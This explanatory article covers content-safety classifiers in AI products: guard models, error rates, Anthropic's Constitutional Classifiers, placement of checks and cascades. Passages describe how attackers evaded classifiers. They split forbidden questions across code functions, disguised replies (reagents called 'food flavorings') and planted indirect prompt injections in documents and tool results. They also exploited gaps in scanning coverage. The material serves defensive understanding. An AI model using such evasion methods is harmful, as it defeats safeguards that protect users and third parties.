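# Content-safety classifiers in AI products: how companies use them and how well they work

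## What is a content-safety classifier?

A content-safety classifier is a model that labels a text or an image as allowed or not allowed under a written policy. Companies that offer chatbots, writing assistants or image generators run one alongside the main model, which carries out the user's request. The policy describes what the company does not want in its product, such as instructions for making weapons or encouragement of self-harm. Its list of harm categories is called a taxonomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares a classifier to the labeller behind an email spam filter. A spam filter sorts mail but does not write or answer it. Similarly, a classifier does not chat or complete tasks but works alongside systems that do, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*.

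Content-safety classifiers have several names in the industry, including "guardrail model", "moderation endpoint" and "safeguard". A guard model is a classifier that developers make by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on examples of the new task.

### The path of one message

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's guard model of that name, gives the example of someone asking a chatbot how to buy a tiger in America. Before the main model receives the question, the product's software sends it to the classifier with the policy's categories, a step called the input check. Asking how to buy a tiger breaks no rule, so the classifier returns "safe" and the software passes the question to the main model.

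Suppose the main model replies, "Go to the zoo, steal one." In the output check, the software sends the conversation to the classifier again to evaluate this reply before the user sees it. The classifier returns "unsafe" and a code for the category, criminal planning. The product can then withhold the reply and show something else.

An input check could not have caught this, because the input was harmless. The problem is worse for image generators, because an innocent description can still produce an indecent picture. Inan and colleagues believed they were the first to treat checking the user's message and checking the model's reply as separate tasks for a classifier. Not every product runs both checks, and some classifiers can score the message and the reply in a single call.

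The classifier only labels content, and the product's own code determines what happens next. According to OpenAI's documentation for its moderation service, a developer can request a reply and safety scores for both the question and the reply in one request. The main model "still generates normally", so the developer's code has to check the scores before it shows anything. OpenAI describes the scores as signals for the developer's own policy and advises against treating them as an automatic block. The check can also fail and return an error instead of scores, so someone has to decide in advance what the product does with an unchecked reply.

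The company that makes a classifier is the vendor, and the company that puts it into a product is the deployer. Inworld, which builds AI-driven virtual characters, was an early deployer of OpenAI's classifier, according to *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI is both vendor and deployer in ChatGPT. Vendors leave much of the responsibility to deployers. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells developers that they are responsible for their users' compliance with the law, and Anthropic advises its business customers to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break its rules.

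Users are worse off when a classifier blocks their harmless messages. Its mistakes can also harm people who never use the product. If it misses a request for a stranger's home address or an uploaded image of a child's abuse, the stranger or the child is harmed. Sexton (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction*, writes that every re-upload of such an image continues the child's victimisation. Sexton is chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works against such material. He also wants robust redress for people whom a detection system flags by mistake.

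### Refusals, keyword lists and hash matching

A block by a classifier and a refusal by the main model can look identical to the user. A refusal is text that the main model generates because it was trained to turn down certain requests. A block comes from outside the main model, which may have answered the request if left alone. According to OpenAI's documentation, a refusal that discusses the harmful subject may itself trigger a flag. A careless deployer could therefore block the main model's refusals.

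Keyword lists are an older, cruder method. The software looks for forbidden words and acts when it finds one, whatever the sentence means. A list with "kill" on it will block a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process, but it will miss a threat that uses no listed words. A classifier is supposed to respond to the whole text, but it doesn't always do so. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give an example in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, the paper behind OpenAI's moderation service. Early versions of their model labelled the two words "black women" as hateful with high confidence, in effect working like a keyword list. The researchers responded by adding artificial training sentences built from templates. They labelled an insult as hateful when it was aimed at a group of people, and as safe when it was aimed at a random object, such as a black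 blanket. They report that this reduced the bias to some degree but did not remove it.

Keyword lists are still useful, and OpenAI's child-safety guide recommends blocking known search terms and web addresses for abuse material. For images, it recommends hash matching. *Perceptual hashing technology*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, explains a hash as a fingerprint that an algorithm computes from a file. The software compares an uploaded image's hash with a database of hashes of known illegal images. Cryptographic hashing finds only exact copies, while perceptual hashing also finds near-copies, such as cropped or resized images. The best-known tool of this kind is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College created in 2009.

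Hash matching involves no judgement about what an image shows. A match is good evidence because people have already examined the original. But a new image has no entry in the database, and image generators constantly produce new ones. Lists of known AI-generated abuse images now exist, but somebody has to find an image before it can go on a list. Companies therefore add classifiers to detect abuse images that aren't in the database. OpenAI uses hash matching for known images and a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn for images that may be new. In *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*, from the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child abuse, 57% of member companies reported using at least one classifier for images without a known hash.

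### Why companies add a separate model

One reason to use a classifier, rather than rely on training the main model to refuse, is that rules change and a classifier is easier to update. A deployer that rents its main model from another company cannot retrain it, and even the owner would not want to retrain it for every new rule. Training a classifier takes much less work. Inan and colleagues trained the first Llama Guard on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Their dataset had 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, a quarter of which they kept back for testing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a newer type of classifier that takes the written policy as input with each message, so a company can change a rule by editing a document. OpenAI writes that it often launches new models under stricter policies and adjusts those policies as it learns about the risks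 in use.

The main model's training also fails in some conversations, and users look for wordings that get around it. If a classifier checks the output, a user who gets the main model to write a forbidden answer still has to get that answer past a second model. OpenAI calls this "defense in depth". How much protection it adds depends on how different the two models are. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes Anthropic's classifiers as Claude models with special prompts or fine-tuning, so they could share blind spots with the main model.

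A classifier can also record a category and a score for every message, whereas a refusal is recorded only as a sentence in the transcript. OpenAI suggests developers use these categories and scores for logs, audit trails and human review queues. Anthropic uses its classifiers to help decide whether to act against an account, and it looks for patterns of violations before it warns or bans anyone.

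Markov and colleagues also name a commercial motive. A model provider's customers may want tighter control over content than the provider does, because they work in a sensitive setting such as education or want to reduce "brand risk". A classifier gives them that control without requiring the provider to change the main model for everyone else.

### The two errors

A classifier can flag a harmless message (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a miss). In a hypothetical set of 1,000 messages, of which 50 are harmful under the policy, it could make at most 950 false positives and 50 misses.

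| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful message | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless message | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come out of this table:

- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags: 38 / 950 = 4%.
- The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that it lets through: 10 / 50 = 20%.
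- Recall is the share of harmful messages that it catches: 40 / 50 = 80%. Recall and the miss rate always add up to 100%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 40 / 78 = 51%.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.51 × 0.80 / (0.51 + 0.80) = about 0.63.

Some testers report specificity, the share of harmless messages that the classifier leaves alone. Here it is 96%, the false-positive rate turned round.

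Almost half of the flags in the table are wrong, even though the false-positive rate is only 4%. Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by nineteen to one, so 4% of them is nearly as many messages as the classifier correctly flags. The imbalance can be far greater in real traffic. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled.

For the same reason, accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is close to useless here. The classifier in the table is right 95.2% of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 95.0% of the time. Markov and colleagues had this problem when they audited the people who labelled their training data. Because nearly all the samples were harmless, labellers and auditors appeared to agree closely whatever the labellers did. So for each category, the team audited ten samples that the labellers had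 marked as undesired and ten that the model rated as probably undesired, and computed F1 on those.

F1 also has a weakness: it can give the same score to classifiers that make very different errors. A second, more lenient classifier might catch only 25 of the 50 harmful messages but wrongly flag just 5 of the 950 harmless ones. Its F1 would also be 0.625, or 0.63 rounded, even though the first classifier catches 40 harmful messages and wrongly flags 38 harmless ones. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, suggests that a social platform or consumer chatbot should lean towards the lenient type, and a clinical or child-safety tool towards the strict one.

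These rates also depend as much on the test messages as on the classifier. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documentation gives Llama Guard 3 a false-positive rate of 2.8% on XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts contain words that often appear in unsafe requests, and 12.6% on OR-Bench, which also tests for over-blocking. Each rate also depends on someone's decision about which messages were harmful.

### From reader comments to guard models

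The tools began with reader comments on news sites. In February 2017, Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw released Perspective, a service that scored comments for "toxicity" (Fortune, 2017). Publishers used it through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send text to another's and get an answer back. Google's *When computers learn to swear* explained that the score reflected how similar a comment was to comments that people had called toxic or likely to drive someone out of a conversation. The publisher decided how to use the score, and could send the comment to a moderator, warn the commenter, or let readers sort by toxicity. The New York Times, an early partner, had a team that read about 11,000 comments a day before publication and could open comments on only a tenth of its articles. Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day by February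 2021.

Perspective also became a standard tool for AI research, which nobody had planned. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to filter toxic text out of training data in 29. Hartmann and colleagues argue that it was never fit for such a central role. Perspective scored each text without its context and processed only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored one widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which roughly halved the number of toxic prompts. Hartmann and colleagues concede that we know so much about Perspective's faults partly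 because Jigsaw published more about its tool than its competitors did about theirs.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, less than a month from now. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this sort. Nobody will be able to recompute an old score after the shutdown, so Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets.

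OpenAI launched its free moderation endpoint on 10 August 2022. It covered sexual, hateful and violent content and self-harm, and at first developers could use it only on content from OpenAI's own API. In 2024 OpenAI replaced the underlying model with one built on GPT-4o that accepts images as well as text. The current documentation lists thirteen categories. In it, OpenAI warns that it will keep upgrading the model, so deployers who rely on particular scores may have to recalibrate. Hartmann and colleagues see the same dependence that Perspective created, in which deployers rely on a free service that can change while keeping the same name.

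Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. In the accompanying paper, Inan and colleagues criticized existing services, including Perspective and OpenAI's, for not distinguishing between what a user asks and what an AI system answers, and for each enforcing one fixed policy. They also objected that customers could use these services only through an API and could not fine-tune them, and that the underlying models were small. Meta built Llama Guard on a language model with seven billion parameters and published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run and alter it.

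Most products available in 2026 descend from one of these designs. Artificial Analysis compared several of them in partnership with NVIDIA, which had several of its own models in the test. OpenAI's endpoint was the only hosted service, and the rest were models that deployers can download. Many of these, such as Llama Guard 4, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety models, come with their own harm categories. Others, including IBM's Granite Guardian, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take a policy or criterion from the deployer along with the text. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made policies for products with teenage users, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

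## How does a classifier decide that a text is unsafe?

Every classifier applies a policy, but companies give it that policy in different ways. In the oldest design still in wide use, people label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier learns from those labels. Newer classifiers receive the policy's categories, or its full wording, along with each message. Anthropic has language models write the training examples from the policy. The choice of method affects how fast the classifier runs, how easily a company can change the rules, and whether anyone can find out why a message was flagged.

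### A trained scorer

OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns a score between 0 and 1 for each harm category. Markov and colleagues built the original version from a small GPT model. They replaced its final layer, which normally predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), with eight small networks called heads, one for each category. The rest of the model turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its content, and each head turns that list into a score. The scores do not have to add up to 1, so a text can score high for both hate and violence. Separate heads worked better than one shared final layer because the categories interfered less with one another.

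OpenAI's *Moderation* guide shows the current version's full result for a frame from a war film. Violence scores 0.86, graphic violence 0.38, and every other category less than 0.003. The endpoint flags the image for violence but not for graphic violence. A deployer can accept these flags or apply its own thresholds to the scores. Several categories, including sexual content involving minors, cover only text, so an image sent on its own scores 0 in those categories whatever it shows.

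As OpenAI explains, a classifier of this kind has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. It doesn't receive the written policy as input, so it can't cite a rule, and a change of policy requires new labels and new training. It may also learn some categories much better than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that the model scored 0.95 on sexual content but only 0.67 on self-harm instructions and 0.64 on threatening harassment. These scores are AUPRC, which averages precision over all levels of recall, and a perfect score is 1. OpenAI published them in June 2026, but the tests date from September 2024.

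### A guard model that generates "safe" or "unsafe"

Llama Guard keeps the language model's final layer and generates its verdict as text. Inan and colleagues give it a prompt with four parts:

- an instruction to check either the user's messages or the AI system's replies
- a numbered list of harm categories, with a description of what is and isn't acceptable in each
- the conversation
- the required output format.

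Llama Guard 3 must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line of its output. If the text is "unsafe", it lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line. There are fourteen codes, from S1 for violent crimes to S14 for abuse of a code interpreter, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation. The same model checks both users' prompts and the AI's responses, and only the wording of the instruction changes.

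A language model generates text by computing a probability for every token that could come next. "Safe" and "unsafe" are both single tokens in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so a developer can get a score from the probabilities for the first token. Here are three messages with invented numbers:

| Message | Probability of "safe" | Probability of "unsafe" | Score | Printed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
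| How do you buy a tiger in America? | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | safe |
| How do zoos lock their tiger cages? | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.52 | unsafe |
| Help me steal a tiger from the zoo. | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.98 | unsafe |

The score is the probability of "unsafe" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". For the second message, that is 0.50 / (0.46 + 0.50) = 0.52. The calculation leaves out the remaining 0.04, which belongs to other tokens.

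The question about locks and the request for help with a theft get the same printed verdict, although their scores are far apart. A deployer who sets a threshold of 0.8 would block only the theft request, while one who reads only the verdict would block both. Deployers can't set a threshold with some software, such as Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Llama Guard 3, which returns the verdict and the category codes but no score. To get a separate score for each category, a deployer can run the model once per category, with only that category in the prompt.

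Inan and colleagues trained the model to judge text against the list of categories it was given, because otherwise it could have flagged anything that resembled the unsafe examples. In some training examples they deleted the category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe". In others they deleted categories that the text did not violate. They also shuffled the numbering so that the model could not memorise which number meant criminal planning.

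This training lets a deployer change the taxonomy by editing the prompt. On a test set that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.837 with its original categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding descriptions and two to four examples per category raised this to 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own endpoint. Inan and colleagues also warn that, because Llama Guard is a language model, a message may contain instructions that alter or bypass its verdict.

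### A model that reads the policy and reasons about it

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The model reads a developer's policy and a text, writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies. The policy can be about anything. OpenAI's example is a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating, a rule that few vendors would train a classifier for.

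OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and four to six short borderline examples. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually". The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens, roughly a page of text, work best. In one sample result, the model returns a verdict of 1 (a violation), the numbers of the rules involved, and a one-sentence explanation that the text compares a protected group to animals. The result also includes a confidence rating of "high", but this is a word the model generated, so a deployer can't set a threshold on it as it could on a probability.

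The model is an open version of Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI built for its own products. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by giving a model policies, asking it to label texts according to them, and rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts. OpenAI uses the tool to check images and Sora 2 videos during generation, and to review conversations about biology and self-harm.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which each model had to apply several policies to a text at once:

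| Model | What it is | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | OpenAI's internal tool | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Larger open safety model | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Smaller open safety model | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | General-purpose model | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Starting point for the larger safety model | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Starting point for the smaller safety model | 32.1% |

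These low figures come from a strict measure, which gives a model credit for a text only if its verdict is right under every policy in the prompt. If the policies cover hate, violence and self-harm, and a text violates only the hate policy, a model that flags both hate and violence gets no credit for that text. A classifier that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would be right on all seven only 48% of the time (0.9 to the seventh power). OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so readers can't work out the accuracy on a single policy from these figures.

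The clearest result is the gain from the extra training, which put the safeguard models 13.8 and 11.5 percentage points ahead of the gpt-oss models OpenAI made them from. Their lead over gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model, is only 3 points for the 120b version and less than half a point for the 20b. On ToxicChat, a public test made from users' questions to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking does better than both, with an F1 of 81.0% against their 79.3% and 79.9%. OpenAI's guide reports "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy" when policies are added to the prompt, and suggests that developers experiment with how many they include.

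OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which works directly from a policy, and suggests training such a classifier for more complex risks. A model that reads the policy at run time is most useful to a company with a new rule and few examples of violations.

Other developers have since combined a written policy with numerical scores. Shieldstral, a small model from the French company Mistral, takes a policy, a question and the content, and returns a score. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a study of moderation on the social network Bluesky, researchers ran it ten times on each post, each time with the full policy and a question about a different harm. They called a post safe if every score was below 0.5, and otherwise chose the harm with the highest score. Developers also still build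 classifiers with a fixed policy. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard with a new classifier that receives no policy at run time.

### A classifier trained from a written constitution

Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and a universal one works on nearly every forbidden question in a field, such as chemical weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. The chemical-weapons version forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. The researchers turn this list into a classifier in four steps:

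1. A language model without safety training writes questions that cover the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model filters out any refusals.
2. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and putting them into known jailbreak formats.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. The researchers add harmless material collected from contractors and fine-tune Claude models on the whole set.

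The result is two classifiers. The first reads the user's prompt, and the second scores the main model's reply after every token, estimating from the text so far how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. During training, every opening portion of a harmful reply is labeled "harmful", even if its first words are harmless.

Because the product can't take back words the user has already seen, the researchers gradually shifted the training towards the highest score reached so far. If the scores at four successive tokens were 0.02, 0.10, 0.65 and 0.30, the highest score so far would be 0.02, 0.10, 0.65 and 0.65. When the score for a token crosses the threshold, the product stops the reply. OpenAI's endpoint returns its scores only after the reply is complete.

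The paper's best-known results come from two systems. The first was an early prototype that Anthropic invited outsiders to attack, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because a fault in the surrounding software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

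Sharma and colleagues achieved the low increases in refusals and computation with a later version, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku with the chemical-weapons constitution. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model. In automated tests, the guarded model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, participants in the bounty programme never attacked this version, and the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

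Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's next version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had found attacks that succeeded because the output classifier evaluated the reply without the question, so they trained a classifier on the whole exchange. The final system also uses linear probes, simple formulas that compute a score from the main model's internal activity. The probes add little computation because they reuse work the main model has already done. The new system flagged 0.05% of production traffic and used a fortieth of the computing power of the team's first whole-exchange classifier.

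### Where the labels come from

A classifier learns to reproduce its training labels, even when they are wrong. Many of these labels come from people. Markov and colleagues found that vague instructions made labellers rely on personal judgement, which produced inconsistent data and made it harder for the model to learn. The researchers held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards.

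Finding enough harmful examples to label is also hard. When Markov and colleagues sampled real traffic at random, only 3.4% of it violated any category. The share rose to about 40% when they used their current model to select texts with harmful or uncertain scores. Meta started with prompts that people had written to provoke a chatbot, which its in-house testers labelled. Even so, only 89 prompts in the first Llama Guard's dataset, fewer than 1%, concerned suicide or self-harm.

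Language models now do part of the labelling. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes using GPT-4.1 to assign harm categories to texts in a public dataset that people had already marked as safe or unsafe. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes using a larger Qwen model to correct labelling errors. This is cheap and consistent, but the new classifier can learn the labelling model's mistakes.

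Some texts have no correct label. *Bielik Guard* (2026) presents a Polish classifier whose developers trained it on the percentage of annotators who put each text in a category, so a text on which people disagreed gets an intermediate value. Testing still required a yes or no, and the developers set the threshold at 60% agreement. The classifier can therefore be marked wrong for flagging a text that more than half of the annotators also flagged.

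A classifier can also learn the wrong pattern from correctly labelled examples if they are unbalanced. In Markov and colleagues' training data, 17 of the 21 examples with the phrase "all immigrants" were hateful, and their model learned to treat the phrase itself as hateful. It also gave high hate scores to texts with a "#", probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets. Alibaba's team found that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made Qwen3Guard more permissive, so the choice of training data affects how strict a classifier is before anyone sets a threshold.

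Random labelling mistakes do less damage than consistent ones. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, corrupted training labels independently of one another and found that a small classifier stayed accurate even with a large fraction of them wrong. But if labellers all misread the same rule, their errors are consistent and the classifier learns the misreading.

To find wrong labels in their training data, Markov and colleagues split the data in two, trained a model on each half and had it score the other half. They audited a sample of the texts where the model's prediction didn't match the label. If more than 30% of that sample had wrong labels, people relabelled all the mismatched texts.

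The same team also generated a synthetic dataset twice the size of their labelled one. They labelled each text by what they had asked the generator to write, without checking the result, and the classifier got worse. But Sharma and colleagues found that more synthetic data made their classifiers more robust. Sharma's team had a much better generator, filtered its output and covered a much narrower field, any of which could explain the difference.

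Errors in test labels distort a classifier's reported accuracy. The developers of HaloGuard, an open classifier trained from a constitution, reviewed 1,420 of its apparent failures on public tests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes 731 of them (51.5%) to wrong labels in the tests and 648 to the classifier. This is not a neutral estimate, because the developers were judging their own product by their own constitution. Some of the labels they counted as wrong may reflect a different policy.

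### What each design gains and gives up

| Design | Speed | How a company changes the policy | What it gets besides a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained scorer | Fast: one pass, with no text to generate | Relabels examples and retrains | A score per category |
| Guard model | Slower if large, but generates only a few tokens | Edits the list of categories | A category code and, if the software keeps it, a score |
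| Policy-reading model that reasons | Slowest: generates its reasoning first | Edits the policy | Rule numbers and a written reason |
| Constitutional classifier | Fast enough to score a reply token by token | Edits the constitution, generates new data and retrains | A score |

*Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, measured how reasoning affects a guard model's speed and accuracy. Without reasoning, a guard model took an average of 0.019 seconds per item. Full reasoning increased that time by 170.7%, and a single sentence of reasoning increased it by 34.9%. The study also compared versions of the same eight-billion-parameter model trained with and without reasoning. On standard safety tests, reasoning raised the average F1 only from 0.832 to 0.841. On tests with custom policies, which sometimes contradicted what the model had learned in training,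 F1 rose from 0.845 to 0.878.

Na found that reasoning gave no gain on standard tests. With the same base model and training data, F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. A much smaller classifier that only outputs labels scored 82.90 and used about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning classifier. Na concedes that the tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, and they did not include custom policies. Together, the two studies suggest that reasoning is worth the extra computation mainly when the policy is new to the model.

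The written reasons are also less informative than they look. Na could read the verdict from the model's internal state early in the reasoning, and regenerating the reasoning changed the verdict for only about 5% of inputs. The training method may encourage this. Sreedhar and colleagues made their training examples by giving another model the correct label and asking it to justify that label. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including wording that does not reflect the policy it was given. A reviewer can use the stated reason to find the relevant rule quickly, but still has to check whether the text breaks it.

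## Where is the classifier placed, and what does it add in delay and cost?

A classifier that checks the user's message can prevent harm, but it has little text to judge. Waiting until the conversation is stored gives it the full text, though by then the user may have acted on the answer. Other checks happen between these two points, and many products combine several.

### The user's message

In the simplest arrangement, the product's software waits for the input check before it calls the main model. The check is meant to catch attempts to jailbreak the model or extract personal data. Artificial Analysis points out that blocking early saves the cost of running the main model, but every user waits for the check, including the great majority whose messages are harmless.

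The software can hide most of this delay by sending the message to the classifier and the main model at the same time. Suppose the classifier takes 0.2 seconds and the main model takes 0.6 seconds to produce its first word. Running them in parallel takes 0.6 seconds instead of 0.8, so the check adds no delay. If the classifier flags the message, the software cancels the reply, as TrueFoundry's gateway software does, but the deployer still pays for whatever the main model has already generated. The software also has to hold back the model's first words and any actions until the classifier returns its result.

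Neither arrangement helps if the message looks harmless. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, then told the main model to reassemble and answer it. An input check can also miss a request that a user spreads over several messages. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, documentation from 2024, describes a filter that checked the user's latest message, but not earlier ones, for four categories of harm.

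### The reply

A check on the finished reply covers everything the main model wrote, but the user sees nothing until the check is over. If a reply takes ten seconds to generate, the wait for the first word grows from perhaps half a second to more than ten seconds. Chat products avoid this wait by streaming, or showing the words as the model generates them.

When a product streams a reply, the classifier can check only the text generated so far, and a harmful reply may begin harmlessly. The product must either hold text back until the classifier has checked it or show it immediately and retract it if the classifier flags it. Retraction is a weak remedy because the user may already have read or copied the text, and it may be too late to retract text that the deployer's software has passed to another program.

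Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers both options in its Bedrock Guardrails service. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default is a synchronous mode, which holds each chunk of the reply until the scan is complete. The asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background and blocks later ones once it finds a violation. It adds no delay, but users may see inappropriate text before the scan finds a violation. It also can't mask personal information, because the software would have to do that before sending the text.

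Checking a reply repeatedly as it is generated creates more chances for a false alarm, and a single flag ends the reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore smoothed the scores of their linear probe. They averaged over 16 tokens at a time in training and keep a running average in use, so one odd token is unlikely to stop a harmless answer.

Some attackers got past Anthropic's earlier output classifier, which did not receive the question, by disguising the reply, for example by persuading the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". Such disguises also make the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the output, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The researchers were worried by the gap between the two because it suggested that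 attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Documents, files and tool calls

Many assistants also process web pages, emails and files that the user did not write. An attacker can hide instructions to the model in them, which is called indirect prompt injection. A classifier that checks only the user's message will miss these instructions.

Hosted services cover this position unevenly. In Microsoft's 2024 documentation, the developer had to mark which parts of a prompt were documents. The service could then search those parts for hidden instructions, but not for hate or violence. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, from early 2025, lists the check for hidden instructions as off by default and the check for jailbreaks in the user's own message as on. Google's Model Armor doesn't screen PDFs and other uploaded files when it runs as a built-in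 part of the Gemini platform, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. The deployer has to send them to Model Armor separately. With AWS's service, the developer can submit any text for a check at any point, without calling a main model, according to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026).

An agent, an AI system that uses tools such as a search engine or an email account, adds two more places for a classifier. A check before the tool runs can stop the action. A check afterwards can catch passwords or hidden instructions in what the tool returns, but it can't undo an action such as sending an email. Microsoft supports both positions, but only in preview, and Google Cloud also lists its check on tool traffic as a preview. In June 2026, AWS introduced a way to run individual checks separately, such as the one for prompt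 injection (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026).

Companies can easily leave a gap in what gets scanned. On Microsoft's platform, an agent's guardrail (its set of checks and responses) completely replaces that of the underlying model. In Microsoft's own example, the agent's guardrail checks for violence only in the user's message and the final answer, so the service doesn't scan tool calls or their results for violence, even if the model's own guardrail would.

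### Stored conversations

Checking conversations afterwards adds no delay. The company can use a slow, expensive classifier, give it the whole conversation and compare many conversations from the same account. This can catch a user who asks for one harmless-looking piece of a plan each day, a pattern that checks on single messages would miss. But it comes too late to stop the user from getting the first answers. Microsoft's 2024 documentation describes monitoring of this kind, separate from the content filter, for signs that a customer is breaking the terms of service.

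OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner, its internal policy-reading classifier, asynchronously, so the user doesn't have to wait for the result. OpenAI can still intervene if the classifier finds something unsafe.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks everything and passes suspicious items to a more expensive one. Suppose a product receives one million requests. The first stage costs 1 unit per request, the second costs 50, and the first stage passes on 3%:

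- First stage: 1,000,000 × 1 = 1.0 million units
- Second stage: 30,000 × 50 = 1.5 million units
- Total: 2.5 million units

Running the second stage on everything would cost 50 million units, twenty times as much.

The saving comes with lower recall. Say 1,000 of the million requests are harmful. If the first stage catches 95% of them and the second stage catches 90% of the 950 passed on, the cascade catches 855. Its recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, lower than that of either stage, because the second stage never receives the 50 requests that the first one missed. The 90% is the second stage's recall on the harmful requests that reach it, which may be higher than its recall on all harmful requests because both stages tend to catch the most obvious ones.

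False-positive rates multiply in the same way, so fewer harmless requests are blocked. The first stage in this example passes on 29,050 harmless requests. If the second stage wrongly flags 1% of them, the product blocks about 290 harmless requests out of nearly a million. The first stage can therefore be oversensitive without annoying many people. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares a first-stage flag to referring a request to a manager instead of turning it down. A deployer would normally set the first stage's threshold low, to keep its recall high, and leave precision to the second stage.

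OpenAI's cascade for biology and self-harm first uses small, fast classifiers to find content on those subjects. Safety Reasoner then checks that content against a detailed taxonomy. Anthropic's first stage instead screens for signs of a jailbreak.

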